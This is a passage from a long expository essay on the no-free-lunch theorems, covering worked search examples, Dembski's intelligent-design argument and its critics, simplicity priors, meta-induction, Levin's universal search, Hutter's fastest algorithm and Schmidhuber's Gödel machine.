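Both sums run over all the functions f, and P is the probability that the procedure obtains the sequence d when it searches f. If the procedure uses no randomness, P is always one or zero, so each sum counts the functions that produce d. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores obtained, such as the best score so far, therefore has the same average for A and B.

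The computer scientist Joseph Culberson suggested a way of looking at the theorem that makes it almost obvious. Suppose the scores are 0 and 1, and someone tosses a coin to decide the score of each new candidate when the procedure tries it, rather than fixing the objective function in advance. This is equivalent to drawing a function at random from all the possible ones. Because the tosses are independent, the scores already seen don't help predict the next one, and it makes no difference which new candidate the procedure tries.

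Wolpert and Macready turn this into a proof by induction on the number of tries, m. Whichever candidate a procedure tries first, |Y|^(|X| − 1) of the functions give it any particular score. Whichever candidate it tries next, those functions split into |Y| equal groups according to the score they give that candidate. After m tries, any given sequence of scores comes from exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions, whatever the procedure.

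### Three candidates

Suppose there are three candidates, a, b and c, and each scores 0 or 1. That makes 2³ = 8 possible scoring functions. The table shows whether each of two simple procedures finds a 1 within two tries.

| Scores of a, b, c | Trying a then b | Trying c then a | Scores never fall from a to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | found | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | found | no | no |
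| 0, 1, 1 | found | found | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | found | found | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | found | found | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | found | found | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | found | found | yes |
| Total found | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | |

A more elaborate procedure could try b first, then c if b scored 1 or a if b scored 0. It would also find a score of 1 for six of the eight functions. Its two tries can produce the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each sequence comes from two functions, and only 00 contains no 1.

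Now suppose we know that the scores never fall as we go from a to b to c. Only four functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Trying a then b finds a 1 in two of them. Trying only c finds a 1 in three, and no procedure could do better, because 000 has no 1 to find.

The other four functions cancel out the advantage of trying c then a, which succeeds on three of them, while trying a then b succeeds on all four. This doesn't matter to someone who will only meet functions whose scores don't fall.

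### The exact condition

We can also give the functions different probabilities instead of ruling some out. To get a procedure's overall chance of success, we then multiply its chance of success on each function by that function's probability and add up the results. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats this formula as central to the subject. A procedure does well if it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, meaning it succeeds on the functions that are likely to come up.

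The theorem can hold even when the functions are not equally likely. In the example with three candidates, suppose each function with a single 1 has a probability of 20%, each function with two 1s has 10%, and 000 has the remaining 10%. Trying a then b fails on 000 and 001, so it succeeds 70% of the time. Trying c then a fails on 000 and 010, so it also succeeds 70% of the time. But if the probability of 001 rises to 30% and that of 010 falls to 10%, trying a then b succeeds 60% of the time and trying c then a succeeds 80%.

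The first set of probabilities gives a tie because it treats 001, 010 and 100 alike, and likewise 011, 101 and 110. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that this is the exact condition, and Thomas English and others reached the same result independently. All search procedures tie, on every measure of performance, if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates leaves a function's probability unchanged. (Two particular procedures can tie on one measure in many other cases. If 001 and 010 are the only possible functions, trying a then b and trying c then a succeed on one each.)

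This condition fails as soon as we know something about which candidates have similar scores. When the score is the number of ones in an eight-bit string, changing one bit changes the score by only one, although scores run from 0 to 8. Most shuffles destroy this pattern and can put a score of 0 next to a score of 8. Igel and Toussaint show that if the scores of neighbouring candidates never differ by the full range, the set of possible functions can't be closed under shuffling, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

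Knowing the pattern can save a lot of work. Igel and Toussaint give (|X| + 1) / (n + 1) as the average number of tries needed to find one of n best candidates when the theorem applies, where |X| is the total number of candidates. Any procedure therefore needs 257 / 2 = 128.5 tries to find the single best eight-bit string, averaged over every way of shuffling the strings' scores. On the unshuffled function, a procedure that flips one bit at a time and keeps the improvements needs at most nine.

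Practical problems often have this pattern. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 50 cities can swap two neighbouring stops and leave 48 of the 50 legs unchanged, so similar trips tend to have similar lengths. If someone shuffled the lengths among the trips, there would usually be no map of cities that could produce them. McDermott cites proofs that this problem and other common ones do not meet the theorem's condition.

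Few collections of functions are closed under shuffling. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible collections are, and with four candidates, 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint calculated how quickly the proportion falls. But Whitley and Watson pointed out that if we draw collections at random, any particular one is extremely improbable, including the one we care about. Real problems don't come from such a draw, so the argument from neighbouring scores is a more convincing reason than this count to think that few real problems meet the condition.

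If the condition is broken, some procedures must differ on some measure of performance, but the difference may be tiny and may favour a procedure nobody has thought of. For example, if 001 has a probability of 13%, 010 has 12% and the other six functions have 12.5% each, trying a then b succeeds 74.5% of the time and trying c then a succeeds 75.5%. Igel and Toussaint therefore say only that a "free appetizer" is possible.

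### Almost no free lunch

Most of the functions in the theorem's average would never come up in practice. A typical function on 100-bit strings has no description much shorter than a table of all its scores, which would have about 10^30 entries. The computer scientists Droste, Jansen and Wegener objected to the theorem for reasons like these, but in 2002 they also proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem that does not depend on functions this complex.

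They start with a function that some search procedure handles well and show that many other functions are nearly identical to it and take only slightly longer to describe, yet the procedure almost always fails on them. For example, suppose a procedure looks for the 100-bit string with the most ones and can try a million strings. There are about 10^30 strings, so the procedure must have less than one chance in 10^24 of trying at least one of them. If that string's score is changed to 101, the new rule is "count the ones, except that this string scores 101", which takes only about a hundred extra bits to write down. That string is now the best, and the procedure will almost certainly miss it.

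So a function with a simple description can be hard to search. But the procedure in the example can still find a string that scores 100, which is nearly as good, and another procedure would be just as likely to miss the hidden string unless it happened to look in the right place. The result would matter much more if the hidden string were the only one worth having. An intelligent program would be like that if no simpler program related to it were useful. EQU was in that position in the Avida populations that were not rewarded for simpler functions.

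### When candidates compete with each other

Some search procedures are better than others on average across all problems when the candidates have to be good against opponents. In the original no-free-lunch theorem, a single try reveals a candidate's score. In a game, a move may be only as good as its result against the opponent's best reply, but a single try reveals its result against only one reply.

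Wolpert and Macready illustrate this in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* with a game in which the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff to the player is 1/2 or 1, which gives 16 possible games. The player can practise before choosing a move for the real contest, where the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player.

Suppose the player has tried each move against the second reply, and move 1 earned 1/2 while move 2 earned 1. The worst payoff from move 1 must be 1/2. The worst payoff from move 2 is 1/2 or 1, depending on the untested reply, and averages 3/4 over the four games that fit these results. Choosing move 2 is therefore better on average than choosing move 1, and never worse. Averaging over all 16 games doesn't remove this advantage.

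The choice of practice games matters too. Suppose there are ten moves with ten replies to each, every payoff from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the player has time for ten practice games. According to Wolpert and Macready's formulas, a player who tests all ten replies to one move can expect a worst payoff of about 0.123. A player who tests one reply to each of the ten moves can expect only about 0.100, because a good result against one reply is weak evidence about the worst of ten. That is not much better than the 0.091 expected without practice.

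Hillis's experiments with parasites had this structure. The solutions were methods for sorting lists, and the parasites were lists chosen to make those methods fail. In problems of this kind, some ways of choosing tests and picking a winner do better than others on average across every possible table of results.

This exception applies only when the search produces a champion that someone then judges by how it performs against opponents it may not have met. Species normally evolve alongside each other without producing a champion for a final contest, and Wolpert and Macready conclude that the no-free-lunch theorem still holds in that case. They assume that the same combination of strategies and population sizes never recurs, and average over every possible rule for how strategies affect population sizes.

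### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows some methods to be better than others in practice, although some writers come close to suggesting otherwise. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian point out that an algorithm that does better than average on a set of tests must do worse than average across all the problems outside the set. They conclude that anyone who uses tests to claim that an algorithm is better is "actually proving it's worse".

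This conclusion follows only if the problems outside the test set are all equally likely to turn up. In practice, a company that tests a method on last year's delivery routes will use it on next year's routes, which are far more like the tests than like a random function.

The loss on the other functions is also spread very thinly. There are about 10^244 ways of giving eight-bit strings scores from 0 to 8. If a procedure beats random search by ten points on each of a billion of these functions, it must lose ten billion points over the rest, an average of about 10^−234 points per function. McDermott explains that most of these functions have no structure that a procedure could exploit or be misled by, so it does about as well on them as random search.

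McDermott also found researchers making the opposite mistake of treating ordinary experiments as confirmation of the theorem. One team compared several algorithms in 42 experiments on traffic simulation, found that their performance varied a lot, and announced that this proved the theorem valid in their field. But 42 experiments are far too few to support any conclusion about an average over all functions, and the theorem already has a mathematical proof.

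Wolpert says that the equal weighting is a tool for studying how well procedures match problems, and was never a claim about the world. He and Macready conclude that a procedure has to suit the particular structure of a problem, so it isn't enough for the problem to have some structure. If we know only that some problems are more probable than others, we have no more reason to climb hills than to descend them. A procedure's past success does not formally settle whether it will suit the next problem either, which is a version of the problem of induction.

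McDermott accepts the mathematics but thinks many general-purpose methods already suit the problems people care about. He quotes English's remark that "hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems". Researchers have kept and varied the methods that seemed to work and dropped the others. This process resembles artificial selection, and it could have adapted the methods to common kinds of structure without anyone writing those structures down.

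The theorem does not rule out a generally capable system either. Hill climbing beats random search at counting ones without being specialised to that problem, because it works on any problem where small improvements tend to lead towards large improvements. Ho and Pepyne, whom McDermott quotes, therefore went too far when they claimed that one strategy can outperform another only if it is specialised to "the specific problem under consideration".

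A generally capable system would have to do well on the tasks that people, or other agents, want done. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have called these the "AI-set", meaning all the tasks an intelligent agent should be able to learn. The AI-set is a tiny part of the set of all functions, so a system could do well on all of it and do poorly only on functions that nobody will ever meet. The theorem also compares functions on one search space at a time, so being good at planning round trips doesn't imply that a system must be bad at proving theorems.

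The theorem applies to a person trying candidates in a sealed box just as much as to a computer. People are still competent at a wide range of tasks, so the theorem does not rule out such competence.

People also usually know more about a problem than the scores of the candidates they have tried. Someone told to "find the eight-bit string with the most ones" can write down 11111111 without trying any other string. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of reasoning, because it applies to procedures that learn about a function only by scoring candidates. It doesn't cover gradient descent either, which uses the slope of the error as well as its value.

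### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski, the advocate of intelligent design whose idea Jonathan Bartlett applied to Avida, used the theorem against evolution in biology. In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, he argued that undirected evolution cannot produce complex adaptations. *NFL定理をめぐるDembski*, a Japanese wiki page, quotes a summary in his own words. With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

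1. Averaged over all fitness functions, evolutionary algorithms do no better than blind search.
2. Blind search has almost no chance of finding anything as complex as the adaptations we see in living things.
3. Evolution could therefore find them only if the fitness function already contained the necessary information.
4. Information of this kind has to come from design.

The first step is the no-free-lunch theorem. The second is plausible for many adaptations, because there are about 10^130 possible proteins 100 amino acids long. The third is partly right, since trying c first is a good procedure only if c is likely to have a high score. The fourth has nothing to do with the theorem, which describes how procedures perform on functions, not how the functions came about.

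According to *Icons of ID* (2004), Dembski at first gave the theorem a major role in his case but seemed to retreat when critics attacked his use of it. He returned to it in 2005 with a draft paper on what he called the "no free lunch regress". *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005) reports that he emailed the draft to a list of his critics, including Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett and Wolpert. In the draft, he argues that a helpful fitness function must itself be found among all possible ones, and that finding it is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

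Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks developed this into a principle that Dembski calls "conservation of information". Suppose blind search has a chance p of finding the target and a better search has a chance q. They measure the improvement as log₂(q/p) and call it active information. If the target is one particular string of 100 bits and blind search gets one try, p is 2^−100. A search that is certain to succeed has q = 1, so its active information is 100 bits.

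Dembski and Marks then ask how hard it would be to find such a good search. If we draw searches at random and their average chance of success is p, then at most a fraction p/q of them can have a chance of q or better, because a larger fraction would by itself raise the average above p. The chance of drawing a good search and then succeeding with it is therefore about (p/q) × q = p, the same as the average we started with.

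The arithmetic is correct, and the example with three candidates shows how it works. If exactly one candidate scores 1, a single blind try has one chance in three of finding it. The rule "always try c" is certain to succeed when c is the target. But if we choose at random among "always try a", "always try b" and "always try c", the chance is again one in three.

*Dembski and Displacement* (2006) objects that the regress depends on the same assumption of uniformity as the earlier argument, and that Dembski builds the need for a designer into his framework and then presents it as a conclusion. A calculation about searches drawn at random, with each equally likely, applies to nature only if nature's searches were drawn that way, and Dembski needs evidence that they were.

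### Wolpert's and Häggström's replies

In his review of Dembski's book, Wolpert called its arguments "fatally informal and imprecise" and said they were written in jello. His main technical objection was that the theorem concerns a search of one fixed fitness function, whereas species change each other's surroundings as they evolve. This happened on a small scale in Tierra, where the spread of parasites changed which hosts left the most copies.

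Wolpert was right that evolution does not search a fixed function, but that alone does not exempt it from the no-free-lunch theorem. He and Macready had already proved a second theorem that covers functions that change during the search, provided that we average over all the ways they could change. In his review, Wolpert appealed to new results showing that the no-free-lunch theorem fails in coevolution. Those results concern contests with a champion, and he and Macready wrote in their own paper that the theorem still holds in typical biological cases.

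Eric Holloway, writing on a website for supporters of intelligent design, tried to take advantage of this criticism. *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011) recounts his argument that Wolpert and the biologist Allen Orr had only said that evolution is more complicated than the theorem's simple model, so they had implicitly accepted that the theorem applies to the simple model. That doesn't follow, because someone can point out one flaw in an argument without endorsing the rest of it. But a reply that works even if each genome has a fixed fitness would be better.

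Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) that the argument from these theorems is irrelevant to biology because it assumes that all fitness functions are equally likely. On that assumption, knowing the fitness of one genome would not help us predict the fitness of any other, however similar. Changing a single letter of an animal's DNA would be as bad as replacing its whole genome with random letters.

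We know this is false. A human child has around 60 new mutations among about six billion bases. If each new genome were drawn at random from all possible sequences, almost no child would survive. Biologists call the way fitness varies across possible genomes a *fitness landscape*, and in real landscapes, genomes that differ slightly from a working one very often work too.

Häggström's reply defeats the claim that the theorem rules out evolution, because the theorem's average doesn't describe the landscapes on which organisms evolve. The reply doesn't show that those landscapes contain a path of small, useful steps to an eye or a brain. Evidence for such a path has to come from fossils, genes and living species. Computer experiments are of limited help, because a successful run mainly shows that an evolutionary algorithm suits the landscape its programmers built.

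### Where does the structure come from?

Dembski can still ask why real landscapes have structure that evolution can use. Ordinary physics and chemistry probably explain part of this. How a protein folds depends on many small forces between its parts, and replacing one amino acid usually leaves most of those forces unchanged. In a landscape with no pattern, every small change would have a drastic and unpredictable effect.

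Evolution may also have improved the landscape. Several three-letter "words" of DNA stand for the same amino acid, so roughly a quarter of single-letter changes to a gene leave its protein unchanged. Many others substitute an amino acid with similar chemical properties. The rules that translate DNA into protein are inherited, so selection could have favoured versions in which mistakes did less harm.

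McDermott adds a more general argument from the anthropic principle, the idea that we can only observe a world in which observers could exist. If no search could beat random guessing, evolution could not have produced anyone to study search procedures. Researchers should therefore expect their world to have structure that a search can exploit. This is a good reason not to be surprised by the structure, but it doesn't explain what produced it.

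Someone could answer that a designer chose the laws of physics so that fitness landscapes would suit evolution. The no-free-lunch theorem gives no evidence for or against this view. It is also very different from Dembski's original claim, because on this view evolution can produce complex adaptations without further guidance once the laws are in place.

The question matters in practice to people who want to evolve programs, because they choose the programming language, the kinds of mutation and how to score programs. These choices determine which programs are neighbours and whether neighbours have similar scores. Friedberg's learning machine did badly partly because nearly all the neighbours of a failed program also failed.

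## Can a search procedure be good on every problem that matters?

The no-free-lunch theorem allows one search procedure to do well on all the problems that actually come up, if those problems share some structure. Many researchers think this structure is simplicity.

### Weighting by simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because a program that prints it usually has to store the whole record.

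Few strings are simple because there are few short programs to produce them. There are fewer than 2^(n − 9) programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 512 of the n-bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. An objective function on a finite search space is a list of scores, so simple objective functions are rare too, and complex ones get nearly all the weight in the no-free-lunch average.

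The mathematician Ray Solomonoff and others developed a different weighting, called the universal distribution. It gives a function of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. A function with a complexity of 20 bits gets 2^80 (about 10^24) times the weight of one with 100 bits.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) justify this choice in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* by arguing that if some unknown program produced the objective function, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than all functions alike. Tossing a coin for each bit of a program, which produces any particular 20-bit program with probability 2^−20, leads to almost the same weights. Nobody can calculate the weights exactly, since no method can find the shortest program for every string, but mathematicians can still prove theorems about them.

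### How large is the free lunch?

Under this weighting, search procedures no longer tie. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues use functions that score 1 for a single candidate and 0 for all the rest. If the 1 belongs to the first candidate on the list, the function has a short description however long the list is. If there are 2^100 candidates and the 1 belongs to a typical one, it takes about 100 bits to specify which one. Shuffling the scores turns the first function into the second, but the two have very different weights. Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie requires such functions to have equal weights, so some procedure must beat another on some measure once the search space is large enough. The same holds if the only measure is how many tries it takes to find the best score.

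However, the advantage can be small because of these same functions. Everitt and colleagues call them needle-in-a-haystack functions, since a score of 0 gives no hint about where the 1 is. With 2^100 candidates, a typical one has a weight of about 2^−100, but there are 2^100 of them, so together they keep a fixed share of the total weight however large the search space becomes. Finding the 1 among |X| candidates takes (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average. The expected number of tries over all functions therefore grows in proportion to the size of the search space, even for ideal procedures that no computer could carry out.

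A more general limit also applies to any search procedure that a computer can carry out. A short program can simulate the procedure on every possible function and output one on which the procedure does as badly as possible. Describing this function takes only slightly more bits than describing the procedure, so the function keeps some weight however large the search space is. For a procedure 100 bits long, the weight is around 2^−100. Everitt and colleagues say that a constant this small is mainly of theoretical interest.

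An average over all functions can also be a poor guide to typical performance. Suppose 1% of problems have a single solution among 10^30 candidates, with no clues to where it is, and a procedure solves the other 99% in 100 tries each. Its average is about 5 × 10^27 tries, although it almost always finishes in 100.

A simple function can still be hard to search, as in the "almost no free lunch" theorem. Simplicity helps much more with prediction, because a learner receives the actual outcome whether or not it guessed correctly, while a search procedure receives only the scores of the candidates it tries.

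### Real data and neural networks

The no-free-lunch theorem has a version for learning from examples. Every learner gets 50% of the unseen questions in a set of yes/no questions right, averaged over all possible sets of answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this matters little in practice, because real data are simple and neural networks are biased toward simple answers.

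Goldblum and colleagues tested the first claim by compression. Suppose a dataset has a million yes/no labels, which take a million bits to list. A network that is right 90% of the time, and 90% confident each time, can compress the list to about 470,000 bits. If storing the network takes another 100,000 bits, the total is 570,000. Fewer than one in 2^400,000 random lists could be shortened that much. They found large savings of this kind on most of the tables they tried and on two standard collections of small photographs.

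For the second claim, they took networks designed for images and trained them on tables of data about topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column of a table became one pixel. The networks' design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which made no sense for columns in a table, but the networks still did well.

They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences made by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced simpler sequences than coin tosses would, so the preference must come partly from the network's design.

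This is good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many kinds of data. People thought these datasets worth collecting, presumably because they expected to find a pattern, but they also want learners to do well on such data. The match with Kolmogorov complexity is only rough. The formulas used only addition, multiplication and division. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computing per input, so they can't carry out many simple algorithms that need more.

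### What justifies expecting simplicity?

Simple rules have worked well so far, but this supports using them tomorrow only if tomorrow will be like the past. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't use experience to show that it will be without already assuming so. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) illustrates the circularity with an example from Wesley Salmon. People who always predict the opposite of what has happened before can argue that their method has failed in the past, so by that same method it will succeed in future.

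Giving equal weight to every possibility makes learning impossible. If it has rained for 99 days in a row, only two 100-day sequences fit the record, one in which it rains again and one in which it doesn't. With equal weights, the chance of rain on day 100 is still 1/2. Schurz's *Meta-Induction* (2020) describes Wolpert's version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning as a generalisation of this result.

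In *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, Lauc (2018) thinks the theorems correspond to a different puzzle, which Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Goodman called a thing "grue" if people examine it before a certain date and find it green, or if they don't examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Even if we expect the future to resemble the past, we still have to decide whether the next emeralds will be green like the old ones or grue like the old ones.

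"Green" seems simpler than "grue" only because English has a word for it. In a language with basic words for "grue" and "bleen", "green" would need a longer definition that included a date. Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness. Switching programming languages changes any string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which hardly matters for very long strings. But for any particular string, someone could design a language in which a one-bit program produces it, so we can't use simplicity to settle a particular prediction until we have chosen a language.

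*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that a further procedure cannot settle the choice of language for us, because any procedure for judging whether a way of describing a problem is adequate has choices of its own built in.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that our world is clearly full of structure, and that pessimism about general learning contradicts our experience. An engineer could reasonably accept that reply, but it does not answer Hume, because he was asking what entitles us to rely on experience.

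### Following the best predictor

Schurz answers Hume with *meta-induction*, which means choosing between methods of prediction by their track records. This doesn't assume that the world is simple, or even regular. In the basic version, you copy whichever method has predicted best so far, even if that means copying astrologers instead of scientists.

This basic version can fail badly. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, always make opposite predictions, and you copy A when they are tied. A gets the first one wrong, so B is ahead and you copy B. B gets the second one wrong, which ties them again. If this pattern continues for 100 predictions, A and B will each have been right 50 times and you will never have been right.

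Schurz therefore recommends averaging all the forecasts, with each method's weight growing exponentially with its total score. In the example, if each prediction loses points in proportion to its distance from the outcome, the weighted average scores about 45 out of 100. For m methods and n predictions, its success rate is never more than 1.77 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best method. With ten methods, this limit is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.85 after 100,000. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events, including sequences chosen by someone trying to fool you.

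The guarantee is relative to the methods available, so if they are all useless, meta-induction is useless too. Schurz accepts this and claims only that meta-induction is the best policy for using whatever methods we have. He then points out that inductive methods have predicted better than the alternatives we know of, so by meta-induction we should keep using them. He thinks this appeal to past success is no longer circular, because the case for meta-induction was purely mathematical.

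Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, agrees with the mathematics but does not think it solves Hume's problem. Cross-validation, a standard machine-learning technique, tests several methods on data they haven't seen and uses the one that does best. Wolpert imagines "anti-cross-validation", which uses the method that does worst. If every answer so far has been yes and every later answer is no, anti-cross-validation can do better than chance while cross-validation does worse. Averaged over all possible worlds, or over all possible ways of weighting them, the two do equally well.

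Two methods with the same average can still perform differently in individual worlds. Suppose method A is one point behind method B in 90 worlds and nine points ahead in the other ten. The averages are equal, but A is never far behind and is sometimes far ahead. Wolpert says that meta-induction has an advantage of this kind. But under conventional decision theory only the average counts, so he doesn't see this advantage as a reason to prefer it. He also doubts that the guarantee has much to do with science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every observation.

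In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz replies that anti-cross-validation wins only if meta-induction has no access to anti-cross-validation's predictions. If it has access, it will follow anti-cross-validation once that method starts doing better. He also argues that averaging over all ways of weighting the worlds is just another way of weighting them equally. This is correct, but his example doesn't show it. He supposes that a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and points out that the chance of heads is then 1/2, but that is true only of the first toss. After three heads in a row, the chance of a fourth is 4/5, so his example allows learning from experience.

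Schurz has the better case if we want to avoid doing much worse than an available method, but Wolpert does if we want a high average without assuming anything about the world. Neither gives us a reason to expect simplicity. Schurz's result does offer a way to hedge, because we don't need to know in advance which method is best if we can try them all without using too much time or computing power.

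### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a similar idea for solving problems, in which the methods are all possible programs. It applies when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number can take a very long time, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, starts with two programs. If we don't know which is faster on a problem, we can run both at half speed and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

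There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have equal shares of the time. Levin gives a program of length l bits a fraction 2^−l, so each extra bit halves its share. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the shares from exceeding one. The search checks each output as a program produces it and stops at the first correct one.

The bound on the running time follows directly. If a program p has length l and needs t steps to produce the answer and have it checked, it receives one step in every 2^l. The whole search therefore finishes after at most about

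2^l × t

steps, or sooner if another program gets there first. Nobody has to know that p exists.

An ordinary computer can take the programs in turn. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with a budget of two steps in the first round and double the previous budget in each later one. In each round, every program that is short enough runs from the beginning for its share of the budget. Suppose a three-bit program, whose share is an eighth of the budget, needs five steps. It gets only four steps when the budget is 32, but gets eight when the budget is 64, and finishes. The rounds up to that point take at most 126 steps, compared with 8 × 5 = 40 from the formula. Starting again in each round multiplies the time by at most about four.

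The table shows what the formula means for a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

| The right program | Slowdown | Total steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 10^12 | 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 10^33 | 4 × 10^16 years |
| 100 bits, with a learned guess of 1/1000 | 1,000 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |

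A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and useful programs are usually much longer. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image recogniser whose code fits into 280 characters, not counting the software library it relies on. At eight bits per character, that is 2,240 bits, and the slowdown would be a factor of about 10^674.

### Within a constant factor

Levin's search is optimal in the sense that its slowdown does not depend on the size of the problem. Suppose a 100-bit program can solve problems of size n in n² steps, while trying every candidate takes 2^n steps. Levin's search needs 2^100 × n² steps, so it becomes faster than trying every candidate when n reaches about 114. At n = 200, it needs about 5 × 10^34 steps instead of 10^60, which is far fewer, but both are too many to carry out in practice.

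Computer scientists often ignore constant factors because they are small for many algorithms. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, stresses that the theory of optimal search ignores them completely.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives an example that shows how weak the guarantee is. A cruder search numbers all programs, then runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on. Program 1,000 then gets one step in 2^1000. Levin's rule would give it a far larger share, because its length would be perhaps 10 to 20 bits. But Levin's search is itself a program on the list, so the cruder search is slower than Levin's by at most a constant factor, which makes the two equally good by this standard.

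The same reasoning applies to evolution. A genetic algorithm is a program, so universal search runs every genetic algorithm along with every other program. If one of them would solve the problem, universal search will solve it too, taking longer by at most a constant factor. For a genetic algorithm of 5,000 bits, that factor could be 2^5000.

### Learned guesses

The shares do not have to depend on length. *The New AI* gives the general form, in which each program p can have any starting probability P(p) and the search takes about t / P(p) steps. If experience with similar problems lets a searcher give the right program a probability of 1/1000, the slowdown is 1,000, even if the program is 100 bits long (last row of the table).

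The probabilities still have to add up to one, so raising one program's share lowers the shares of others, and a bad guess could leave the right program almost no time. To guard against this, the searcher can spend half the time on the learned guesses and half on Levin's original shares. The slowdown is then at most twice what the better set of shares would give alone, which is 2,000 instead of 1,000 if the guess was good, or 2^101 instead of 2^100 if it was worthless. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a method by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, builds on Levin's search in a similar way, spending half its time extending programs that solved earlier problems and half trying new ones.

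A useful problem solver probably differs from universal search mainly in making good guesses. Levin thinks that people must have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms" built in. Evolution could have produced these algorithms, and neural networks get theirs from training. Universal search finds good guesses only by eventually trying every program that could produce them.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

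Levin's search multiplies the running time by a huge number and works only when answers are easy to check. Marcus Hutter avoided both restrictions for problems with an exact mathematical definition by searching for proofs as well as programs.

His algorithm starts with a slow program, or any other exact specification, that defines the correct answer. It then does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for proofs that some program always gives the same answer as the specification within a stated time limit.
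- It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the problem at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

Hutter proves that for any program p with such a proof, his algorithm takes at most

5 × (time limit of p) + d × (time to calculate that limit) + c

steps. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the size of the problem. He was able to reduce the 5 to just over 4, and Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it as just over 1.

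One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps for matrices with n rows and n columns. Other methods need fewer steps when n is large enough, and nobody knows the minimum. If there is a much faster, undiscovered method that can be proved to work, Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower than that method on sufficiently large matrices.

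The problem is c, which includes the time it takes to find the proof. Hutter estimates it as at least 40 × 2^(L + 1) for a proof of L bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would bring c to over 10^300 steps. Adding c to the running time is better than multiplying by it, but no computer will ever take that many steps. The theorem also leaves out programs that work but have no proof. Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, which would include most of what people mean by intelligence.

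### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's searches never improve their own procedures, however long they run. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to improve its own. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what it knows of its surroundings, and what counts as success. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now will bring more success than leaving the code as it is.

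Some proofs of this kind could be easy. For example, if the machine will run for a long time, it might quickly prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such change is "globally optimal". A machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching and may find a better change later, so the proof has to show that changing now is better than waiting. The machine therefore can't get stuck, as hill climbing can, by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

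The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It compares a change only with what the current proof searcher could find later, and it relies on the axioms being true. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any change, so a machine that starts with a poor problem solver and never finds a proof will keep it. Some useful changes can't be proved useful, as the logician Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics implies, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. The initial proof searcher uses a form of Levin's search, so it begins with the same kind of slowdown, which Schmidhuber puts at a factor of far more than 10^1000 in typical cases.

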